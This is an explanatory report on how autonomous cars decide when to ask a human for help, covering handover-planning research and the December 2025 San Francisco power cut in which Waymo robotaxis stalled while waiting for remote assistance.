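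### A fixed threshold in simulated fog

Some designs set a fixed threshold on a raw score instead of using a probability. Sourav and Cheng (2024), in *Traded Control Transfer for Managing Real-Time Sensor Uncertainties in Autonomous Vehicle*, simulated a car that uses radar and lidar to follow another. For 11 seconds of a 50-second run, fog distorted the lidar readings but not the radar. The vehicle ahead appeared closer than it was, so the car slowed down and came dangerously close to the car behind.

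Their score depends on z, the average difference between the radar and lidar readings:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−10(z − 1))).

When the score reaches the threshold, the driver takes control. The safety gain in the table is the share of the safety margin behind the car that would have been lost without the handover but was preserved by it. The second column comes from solving the formula for z.

| Threshold | Difference between sensors (z) | Safety gain | Needless driver control |
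|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 80.79% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 10.23% | 0% |

Sourav and Cheng chose a threshold of 0.5 as the best balance. But the thresholds are closer together than they look. Lowering the required difference by 14% makes the driver do all the driving, and raising it by 14% loses most of the safety gain. A slightly noisier sensor or thinner fog could have the same effect as either change. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same single scenario they used to test it.

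The researchers chose the score's formula in advance instead of fitting it to failures, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of failure. The threshold also stays the same whether the car behind is 10 metres away or 100. The simulated driver is always ready and sees perfectly through the fog. A real driver would have trouble seeing too, which raises h, the chance of a crash after a takeover. Under the cost rule, the car should need a higher p before it asks, so a threshold tuned for clear air would make it hand over too readily in fog. Sourav and Cheng propose a threshold that adapts to the driver's readiness and the traffic behind, and a fallback for a driver who isn't ready.

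## Planning models that decide when to ask

A car that uses a threshold decides whether to ask at a given moment without considering what it could do next. If the driver ignores a chime, the car can sound an alarm, pull over or take a different road, and the value of the chime depends on those options. Planning models work out the whole sequence of actions in advance. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have developed two such models, one for uncertainty about the driver and the other for uncertainty about which manoeuvres the car should attempt by itself.

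### Planning around a driver who may not be ready

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) considers a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. The driver has to take over before the car reaches any other road, but may be too distracted to do so.

They modelled each request as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates it after every observation. It then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, including penalties for any later actions it may have to take. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken.

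The model of a request has three main parts:

- The state is the time remaining, the last message the car sent, and the driver's condition. The car knows the time and the message, so the driver's condition is the part it has to infer.
- The actions are the messages, which can become more insistent, and an abort, in which the car pulls over.
- The observations come from sensors that monitor the driver and are sometimes wrong.

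The planner also counts the annoyance that messages cause, so it doesn't simply start with the loudest one.

### One request to a distracted driver

The short paper gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. As in the earlier examples, a takeover has an average penalty of 20 and pulling over has a penalty of 50. The car can send one message with 12 seconds left and another with 8 seconds left. If the driver still hasn't taken over with 4 seconds left, it pulls over.

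| | Chime | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in annoyance | 1 | 7 |
| Chance that a watching driver takes over within four seconds | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that a distracted driver takes over within four seconds | 20% | 60% |

After either message, half of the distracted drivers who don't take over at least look up. A camera reports whether the driver's eyes are up or down and is right 80% of the time.

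The car starts with even odds that the driver is distracted. The camera reports "eyes down", which raises the chance of distraction to 80%. If the car now sounds the chime, the chance of a takeover is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. In the other 68% of cases the driver hasn't taken over, but many drivers have looked up, so the chance of distraction falls to 47%.

The camera then takes another reading. If the reading is "eyes up", the chance that the driver is distracted drops to 18%, and a second chime (expected loss 30.3) is slightly better than the alarm (31.6). If the reading is "eyes down", the chance rises to 78%, and the alarm (37.0) is better than another chime (41.0).

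Working backwards from these choices gives an expected cost of 30.2 for starting with the chime, 31.6 for starting with the alarm, and 50 for pulling over at once. The car should therefore start with the chime and choose its next message based on what the camera shows. The driver takes over in 78% of cases, and the car pulls over in the rest.

The order depends on costs that nobody has measured. If the alarm's cost were 5 instead of 7, the car would do best to sound it immediately. Wray and colleagues treat such costs as known, but a designer would have to get them from drivers, who probably differ in how much an alarm bothers them.

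### How the request affects the route

If the camera had first reported "eyes up", the same method would have led to a takeover in 92% of cases. The two reports are equally likely, so the overall chance of a takeover before the camera reports is 85%. The route planner can solve the message problem beforehand and treat the whole exchange as a single step that succeeds 85% of the time.

The route planner uses a map of junctions and roads and tracks who is driving. At each junction, it chooses a direction and who should drive next. The car keeps driving while it asks for a takeover, and control changes at the next junction with the probability calculated for the request.

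Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but ends on an unmapped road, while another takes 24 minutes and uses only mapped roads. If the driver doesn't take over before the unmapped road, the car pulls over, which adds 15 minutes. If there is a 15% chance of this happening, the short route takes 20 + 0.15 × 15 = 22.25 minutes on average, so it is the better choice. If the chance of a takeover fell below about 73%, the car should choose the longer route and not ask the driver to take over.

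The car could also ask one junction earlier, while it can still turn onto mapped roads. If turning off adds six minutes, a failed request delays the trip by six minutes instead of 15, and the average falls to 20.9 minutes. However, the driver then has to drive a stretch that the car could have managed.

Asking earlier also affects whether the system is "strong". Wray and colleagues call a state live if whoever is driving can handle that road. A plan is strong if it guarantees that the car stays in live states, and a system is strong if its best plan is. Otherwise it is weak. A car that asks at the last junction and can't pull over is following a weak plan, because in 15% of cases it ends up driving on a road it can't handle. If it asks one junction earlier and turns onto another road when the driver doesn't respond, the plan is strong even if the car can't pull over.

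Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abort safely by pulling over. Much of the guarantee depends on this assumption, which is doubtful when sensors are failing or the road has no hard shoulder. They also assume that the human can drive on every road, and that the car knows in advance which roads it can handle. In the cost rule, this makes p, the chance that the system fails, either zero or one on each road. The planner therefore handles uncertainty about the driver well but does not account for uncertainty about the car.

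In a longer paper with the same title, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein tested the planner on OpenStreetMap road data from ten cities and reported benefits from sharing the driving. The Recorder (2016), a local newspaper, described the tests as experiments in a driving simulator.

### Competence as the best level of autonomy

The later model drops the assumption that the car knows what it can do. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that learns what the car can do from a human's reactions. The journal article *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) extends this work. Wray and Zilberstein co-wrote both papers.

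Basich and colleagues define a car's competence as the level of autonomy that would have the lowest expected cost for a given manoeuvre in a given situation, if the car knew exactly how likely each human reaction was. If that level requires the car to ask for approval before overtaking on a narrow road, the car acts competently when it asks. Competence in this sense depends on both the car and the human, and they point out that a human who underestimates the car lowers its competence.

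The next table shows the levels and costs used in a simulation of driving through a town. It leaves out the cost of the manoeuvre itself.

| Level | What the human does | Cost if the human accepts the manoeuvre | Cost if the human objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drives | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | Approves or rejects each manoeuvre beforehand | 2 | 5, and the car must choose another action |
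| Supervised | Watches and can override | 1 | 11 |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | 0 | Human would not permit this level |

The driver can approve, disapprove, override the car, or give no feedback. The car uses these responses to estimate how likely each one is in each situation, then plans the route and the level of autonomy for each manoeuvre together. If it predicts frequent objections at a junction, it can ask for help there or avoid the junction.

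With these costs, supervised driving has a lower expected cost than handing over as long as the chance of an override is below 90%. But if the car could predict the human perfectly, it would never need supervision or approval, because it would drive alone where the human would accept the manoeuvre and hand over where the human would object. Basich and colleagues confirm that, in their driving simulations, these two middle levels are never the best choice once the car can predict the human's reactions. The levels are useful because they let the car learn those reactions.

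In their 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues report that a simulated delivery robot also came to rely less on human help. It sought approval for 45.8% of its actions in its first run. By the 150th run, it handed over 12.5% of its actions and did the rest alone.

### How the car earns more freedom

The car starts with a list of the levels of autonomy it may use in each situation. For example, it might at first be allowed to overtake only under supervision. If it expects a neighbouring level to work better, it can ask the human to add that level to the list, but it may not try the level until the human agrees. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration". They prove that if the human finds all the initial permissions acceptable, the car will never act at a level the human would forbid.

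Requiring the human's permission protects against a car that gives itself more autonomy, but this safeguard is only as reliable as the human's judgment of the car. In the experiments, a fixed rule replaced the human's permission. The car could drive unsupervised if it estimated the chance of an override at below 15% in the town, or below 5% in a riskier overtaking task.

Those limits are loose for a real road. In the earlier example with two moments to ask, the car should ask at once if its chance of failure is above 0.45%. Many overrides would not have prevented a failure, so the chance of an override isn't the same as the chance of failure, but a car that meets a 5% limit could still have a serious risk of failing. The limits also make learning look quick, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance of an override is below 5% takes only 59 supervised occasions without one. A limit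 of 0.1% would take about 3,000, as calculated earlier.

### Results in simulated traffic

Basich and colleagues measured "level-optimality", the share of situations in which the car uses its best level. They ran the town simulation on a map based on Amherst, with four simulated humans. Three gave the expected reaction with a fixed consistency of 80%, 90% or 100% and otherwise reacted at random. The fourth started at 60% and became more consistent with each trip.

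On a fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to do clearly better than one that always drove under supervision and didn't plan for the human's reactions. On random routes, it eventually used the best level in every situation it could reach, with each human. The human who was 80% consistent gave about twice as many signals as the others. The car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where the human often objected because of pedestrians and poor visibility.

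In the overtaking task, a parked vehicle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass. It could stop, edge out to see better, or go. The researchers left out the verified level because asking for approval every second could be impractical or dangerous.

| Overtaking experiment | Signals received | Share of situations at the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper | Fewer than 60 | Almost 90% of all situations |
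| 2022 article | Slightly more than 100 | 100% of the situations the car could reach |

In the 2020 version, about a tenth of situations remained unlearned because the car rarely or never encountered them. This did little harm in the experiment, which repeated the same overtaking problem. On the road, deciding correctly whether to ask matters most in rarely encountered situations.

Basich and colleagues simulated all the human feedback, so the results show how well the car learned to predict a set of rules. In the town, every manoeuvre at a junction succeeded, so the car was not about to fail when the simulated human objected to a turn. A car could therefore reach 100% in this test by perfectly predicting the responses of an overcautious human. The overtaking task is closer to a test of safety because it included crashes and penalised them very heavily.

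### What the proof of convergence requires

Basich and colleagues prove that the car will end up using its best level everywhere if four conditions hold:

- The car keeps getting feedback on every manoeuvre in every situation.
- The human's reactions follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, and are reasonably consistent.
- The car can get from its starting permissions to the best level in steps that the human would allow.
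- The car explores until it expects more feedback to be worth almost nothing, and then keeps to the level that looks best.

The proof covers what happens as the number of signals grows without limit, so it doesn't show how long a real car would take. The human may also need time to get to know the car. Basich and colleagues argue that the effect of early mistakes fades once the human's reactions become consistent, provided that the car's abilities stay the same. A software update could change those abilities and restart the process.

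The rule for when to stop exploring measures only the value of one more signal. After a run of overrides, one more signal may not be enough to change the car's choice even though 20 more would, so a car that applied the rule too early could settle on the wrong level.

The condition about consistent feedback depends on a stronger assumption, that the human will stop the car from doing anything it can't do. Distracted supervision would therefore make the car look more competent. Suppose the car needs an override in 20% of its overtaking attempts. An operator who looks away for about a third of the time, as the one in Tempe did, might override in only 13%. If the remaining 7% ended in near misses, the car would count them as successes, and its estimate of how often it needs an override would fall below the 15% limit that allowed unsupervised driving in the town simulation. Failure predictors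 trained on takeovers also overlook failures that the human didn't stop, but here the error also lets the car drive unsupervised.

### Why handing over teaches the car so little

A car that always hands over to its driver in heavy rain collects no data on whether it could have coped, so it has no basis for changing that policy.

The simulated car avoided this trap partly because the penalty for an override was low. It started with even odds of an override in supervised driving, so the expected penalty was 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. This was less than the 10 for handing over, so the car had a reason to try supervised driving. If an override carried a penalty of 40, perhaps because it frightened the driver, the expected penalty would be 21. The car would then hand over every time, and its estimate of the odds would stay at 50%.

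Deliberate exploration can break the cycle, but it is worthwhile only if the later gains outweigh the added penalty of the trial. Suppose the human either always overrides in this situation or never does, with equal odds, so one trial reveals which is true. The trial carries a penalty 11 higher than handing over. If it goes well, driving under supervision reduces the penalty by 9 on each later occasion, or by 4.5 on average given the even chance of a bad result. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if the car will meet the situation at least three more times, which rules out a flooded underpass that it sees once in several years.

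A fleet could spread the trials across its cars, since one car's trial could inform thousands of others. But competence in this model includes the human's reactions, and another car's driver may react differently. A fleet could more easily share evidence about whether the manoeuvre itself succeeded, but the model treats that as already known.

Driving alone can also stop the car from learning, because it learns mainly when somebody checks its work, and it is designed to reduce that supervision. In the 2020 overtaking experiment, the car ended up passing the obstacle entirely unsupervised and received no feedback from then on. If it had been promoted to unsupervised driving by mistake, no override would have revealed the error.

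### When the human seems inconsistent

A driver may react to something the car's planner doesn't account for. Basich and colleagues give the example of a queue forming behind a car that is waiting to overtake. The queue doesn't affect whether overtaking is safe, so the planner leaves it out, but the driver feels pressured and takes control.

Suppose the driver overrides the car 90% of the time when someone is waiting behind and 5% of the time otherwise, and that someone is waiting in 40% of cases. If the planner ignores whether someone is waiting, its data show overrides in 39% of cases, apparently at random. If it includes that information in its description of the situation, the overrides become predictable, and the car can drive by itself when the road behind is empty.

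The 2022 article automates this correction. The car looks for situations where it has plenty of feedback but still can't predict the human's reaction. It then looks for the features that best separate the reactions, among those it records but doesn't use in planning, such as darkness, weather and vehicles behind it. It trains a new prediction model with each candidate feature and tests the model on held-back feedback. In the experiments, the car kept a feature only if the new model was better than chance and improved a correlation score by at least 0.2.

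Basich and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who were cautious in bad weather, embarrassed about holding others up, or in a hurry. In the overtaking task, the car reached the best level in all or nearly all of the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 signals for each person. Without the correction, it often learned to give the human full control, because it couldn't tell when the person would accept its driving. In the town, it added only features that the simulated people used.

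The method works only if the car already records the missing feature. If a driver objects because the road looks icy and the car can't detect ice, the feedback will still look random.

It also can't distinguish good reasons for an override from bad ones. The embarrassed driver in the example may override a car that is correctly waiting for oncoming traffic. The car will then learn to hand over whenever someone is waiting behind, which may spare the driver a struggle for control but also makes a risky overtake more likely. To make the car hand over for safety, a designer would also need to know what happened after the override.

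### Help that is not always available

The cost of help in the model depends on the situation, the manoeuvre, and the car's current and previous levels of autonomy, but not on how tired the human is. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that repeated manual driving tires people and frequent changes frustrate them. Including the previous level accounts for some of this, because the model can add a cost for each switch.

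To do better, the planner would have to track the person's state, as Wray's model of a request does. It could then ask for help only when the help was likely to be good. The 2022 article cites work by Costen and colleagues on modelling the person's state, and a system by Petousakis and colleagues that uses live video to judge whether an operator has attention to spare.

Asking a remote operator for help adds the cost of waiting for one to become free. In the town simulation, asking for approval costs 2 and having the person on board drive costs 10. With those costs, it is better to ask the person on board to drive if the wait for a remote operator adds more than 8. Staffing can therefore change the car's competence, as Basich and colleagues define it, without changing how well the car drives.

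### Doubt about the scene itself

Neither Amherst model covers the uncertainty that mattered most in Tempe, where the software could not consistently classify what its sensors detected. Wray's planner accounts for uncertainty about the driver's condition but treats the state of the road as known. The competence-aware planner assumes that the car identifies its situation correctly, so that each override can be attached to the right one. If the car classifies the road as empty when a pedestrian is crossing, the planner will record the driver's braking as an objection to automated driving on empty roads.

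Basich and colleagues leave the case where a car is unsure of its state to future work. They note that the car can't tell which state caused the human's reaction, and that it isn't obvious what competence should mean for such a car. They also treat the handover itself as a separate problem, so their planner would still need something like Wray's model to decide how to ask.

### Planning for the driver's trust

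A driver may override because the car is about to fail or because the driver doesn't trust it. The competence-aware planner treats both as evidence that it should use a lower level of autonomy. Suppose a driver overrides 30% of overtaking attempts, though only 2% would have failed. The car will keep asking for supervision, and the driver may never learn that most of the overrides were unnecessary.

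*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews trust-aware planners, which treat the driver's trust as another hidden quantity that changes as the driver sees the car succeed or fail. Such a planner can choose an action partly for its effect on trust. For example, it might explain a manoeuvre to a doubtful driver, or start with an easier one.

A reassuring explanation may lead the driver to trust the car more than its performance justifies. If 30% of the overtaking attempts would have failed, the driver is right to intervene, and reassurance makes a crash more likely. Overrides alone can't show whether the car would have failed or the driver distrusted a capable car, so the planner also needs independent evidence of how often the car fails. Feng argues that the aim should be appropriate reliance, and that satisfaction is a poor guide to it. She cites a study in which passengers rated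 a car favourably but still tried to get round its refusal to speed.

Trust also differs from readiness. A driver may be ready or unready to take over regardless of how much they trust the car, so a planner that tracked only trust could ask at the wrong moment. Feng cautions that a model of trust fitted to one route-planning study may not apply to other functions, such as giving advice or driving.

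### Cars that talk to the driver first

Feng's own proposal concerns cars that use language models to talk with the driver. In her example, a car nearing roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance might show understanding or only politeness, and the reply might express confidence in the car more than readiness to drive.

The car's question also changes the driver's behaviour. A camera can detect a glance at the blocked lane, but not whether the driver would have looked there unprompted. A readiness estimate trained on unprompted drivers may therefore be inaccurate just after the car asks a question.

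Wray's model already allows for messages that change the driver's condition, as the chime did in the worked example. But that example had only two messages, and the effect of each could in principle be measured. A language model can produce too many different messages for anyone to measure the effect of each.

Feng proposes that the car plan the conversation and the driving together. Before asking a question, it should work out how long it can wait for an answer, how to drive in the meantime, and what to do if the answer is unclear or never comes. A question is worthwhile only if it improves the decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes.

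That test can be hard to pass, as in the worked example. Suppose the car spends its first four seconds asking the distracted driver a question instead of sounding the chime. The question has a cost of 1, makes half of the distracted drivers look up, and reveals each driver's condition perfectly, but nobody takes over while answering. The expected cost is 32.8, compared with 30.2 for the chime. Even perfect information isn't worth the delay, because a third of drivers would have responded to the chime. If the car had a minute to spare, the question might well be worth asking.

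The paper synthesizes earlier research and has no experiment of its own. Feng suggests comparing a system that plans conversation and driving jointly with one that designs them separately, giving both the same sensors and the same amount of time. She also recommends recording decisions not to prompt the driver. Otherwise, prompts may appear to work only because the car gave them in easy situations or to responsive drivers.

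### Evidence from real cars

Tests outside simulation have covered parts of these planners, but not a planner that decides when to ask an ordinary driver to take over. *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls* (2021) describes a large, controlled real-world study in which distracted participants had to take over from an automated system. The researchers used the data to model the driver's state. A planner like Wray's could use such data instead of invented response rates.

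Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It is still unresolved whether the conversation made them better at taking over.

Wray's doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), applies the handover model to route planning. It also reports a demonstration of a prototype on public roads, but the prototype used a different planner, which decides how to deal with other vehicles and pedestrians at junctions.

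In a preliminary test of the competence-aware planner on a prototype, Basich and colleagues analysed when two safety drivers overrode the car by braking or accelerating. They correlated three types of override with 11 features that the planner used. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, although the article's text gives the maximum as 0.4. A single feature therefore accounted for at most about 30% of the variation in any type of override, though several together might have predicted more.

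The two drivers also reacted differently. One feature was associated with slightly fewer overrides of a certain type for one driver and slightly more for the other. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single model of feedback will suit everyone. This is plausible, but two people are too few to show how much drivers vary. If they are right, a car that has learned when to ask one member of a household may have to learn again for another.

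## San Francisco 2025: robotaxis that asked for help at the same time

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Some stopped at junctions where the lights were out and waited for a person to answer a question.

These cars had no driver, so nobody on board could take over. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo employs remote staff who respond to questions from its cars, a service called remote assistance. The staff give an answer and the car does the driving, so the question isn't a takeover request. But an unsure car still faces the choice in the cost rule between asking a person and acting alone. Waymo's whole fleet shared a few dozen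 remote staff, whereas the cars at Tempe and Tongling each had their own person to ask.

### Why the cars asked

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the day, adds that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check". The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

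Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The car asks staff to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate, then stays stationary until somebody answers, usually promptly. A car using the request design that Inagaki and Sheridan ranked best for a single car would do much the same if nobody answered.

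Waymo says its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Nobody outside the company has checked the number, and it doesn't show how many of those cars asked for help first.

### How the backlog built up

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

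| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | The first traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2.20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3.00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings are losing power |
| About 5.00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
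| 5.43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a fire |
| 5.55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6.00 to 8.00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

The backlog formed at about 5 p.m., so it can't explain the car at the substation, but it fits most of what followed. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 70 as the number on duty at any time for the entire fleet. With more than 2,500 cars, that would be about one assistant for every 36 cars, if as many were working in December.

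CBS News also attributes the stops to the loss of mobile phone coverage, which cut the cars off from Waymo. In its filing, Waymo blames only the volume of requests. Both may have contributed, since a poor connection would slow the answers. But a car that had lost contact completely could not have added to the surge of requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo told the city that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. An earlier suspension would have prevented new trips, but cars already on the road would still have had to cross junctions without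 working traffic lights to reach a depot or a parking space.

### How long the cars stood

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, nearly two per car, and more than 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours.

That total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a traffic jam, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. But it leaves out every stop under two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that much shorter stops can also cause long queues.

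Some published versions of these figures are wrong. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, confusing the number of stops with the number of cars. CBS News wrote that 63 cars had stopped in junctions, but SFCTA gives 63 as the number of times someone had to retrieve a car manually, and Waymo says its retrievals included cars parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city found at least four cases.

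Waymo has not disclosed how long a typical car was stopped. Its public filing included neither an average nor a maximum, and its representatives declined to give city supervisors these figures at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFMTA, Waymo's detailed reports to the CPUC cover the length of its stops, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. The longest delays the city recorded were 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle and 40 minutes for the ambulance. The city counted 42 separate incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff were too busy to record them.

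People trying to report a blocked street also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to messages quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

### Why a rule for one car fails for a fleet

Asking for help can be sensible for each car and still go wrong for all of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every 40 minutes for a reason of its own, such as a badly parked lorry. The staff then get 20 requests a minute on average, and would get more than 40 by chance in only about one minute a month.

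A power cut gives every car the same reason to ask for help. If each car then asks about every 13 minutes, 60 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after those ten minutes, the staff reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so they need another 20 minutes to clear it. By then, the cars have waited a total of 50 hours.

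A single extra request at the start of the surge makes the queue one car longer for the whole half-hour, which adds 30 minutes of waiting, nearly all of it for other cars. Suppose that a crash is as bad as 10,000 minutes of standing still, and that a remote assistant takes half a minute to answer and always prevents the crash. If only the car's own wait counts, it should ask when p, the chance that it crashes by acting alone, is above 0.00005. If the delay to other cars counts too, the threshold rises to about 0.003, 60 times higher. At p = 0.001, the car should therefore ask on an ordinary day but not at the start of a surge, although it is equally unsure in both cases.

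A planner that tracks whether its operator is available could raise its threshold for asking for help as the queue grows, but each car would need to know how many others were waiting. Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the CPUC that its driver-assisted cars completed all their rides that day. Each had its own driver, which is more expensive, but no car had to wait while an operator handled another car's request.

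Real traffic is worse than the example, because a stationary car takes up road space. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If staff handle each request separately, they may clear a car to go while the one blocking it is still waiting for help.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so its managers can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dark signals. Waymo's director of product management said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a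 system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Marking the region makes sense because knowing the common cause of the requests helps every car there interpret what it sees. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is normally dark, and that a car mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. When the car sees a dark signal on an ordinary day, there is about a 9% chance that the signal is working, which is high enough to justify asking. If half of the signals in the region are known to be dark, that chance falls to about one in 10,000. One message from headquarters can therefore resolve an uncertainty that hundreds of cars would otherwise send separate requests about. Preventing only some of the requests can be enough. In the queue example, removing a third of them would have prevented the backlog.

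Waymo says that marking a region reduces requests, which is likely given the design. But it has not disclosed how many requests its cars made on 20 December, so outsiders have no baseline for later numbers.

### More cars acting alone

A car can use a message about the blackout to confirm that a traffic light is out, but not that the junction is safe to cross. Junctions become more dangerous in a power cut. Police officers direct traffic by hand, and human drivers forget to take turns or disagree about whose turn it is. Under the new system, cars will ask for less help in these conditions.

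The Taxi Workers Alliance, a competitor of Waymo, repeats online comments from the day of the power cut that described Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping and narrowly missing other vehicles. The comments are unverified. If they are accurate, some cars were already too confident before Waymo made them more decisive.

Small risks add up over a fleet. If each unassisted crossing had a one in 10,000 chance of a crash, 7,000 crossings would lead to 0.7 crashes on average. In the queue example, a car with that level of risk should still cross without asking during a surge, because the delay from its request would do more harm. But a car that sees an officer waving, or another driver failing to stop, may face a much higher risk and should still ask. During a blackout, it would be safer for Waymo to raise the threshold for requests than to stop them altogether, though what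 its director described is closer to stopping them.

The marker also helps only with blackouts. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards on robotaxis in emergencies and at major events, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, floods confused several of the company's cars (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). The same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after incidents in roadworks (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A flood or a street festival, like a power cut, can make many cars unsure at once, and Waymo would have to recognise each kind of event before it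 could send the cars useful information.

### What regulators have asked about remote assistance

The CPUC first asked about the number, length and causes of the stops in January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo initially refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that there had been 1,593 stops. It also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules on robotaxi services. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports, but has no section on remote assistance or power cuts.

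The DMV has gone further, though mainly on how emergency workers reach a company. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies had until 1 July to set up a dedicated emergency phone line and give each car a voice link to a remote human operator. These requirements address the hotline delays but don't limit how long a car may wait for a response when it requests help.

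Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should make sure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters report that Cyprus Mail republished. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and to let cities see where cars stop and for how long. A bill by state senator David Cortese would require remote staff to be based in the United States and set a minimum number in proportion to the fleet, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted.

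Such a ratio would help only if legislators based it on the worst day. In the example with 800 cars, ordinary demand keeps ten people busy, and the power cut raises that to 30. An earthquake that made every car ask for help every five minutes would raise it to 80, or one person for every ten cars, and 70 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.
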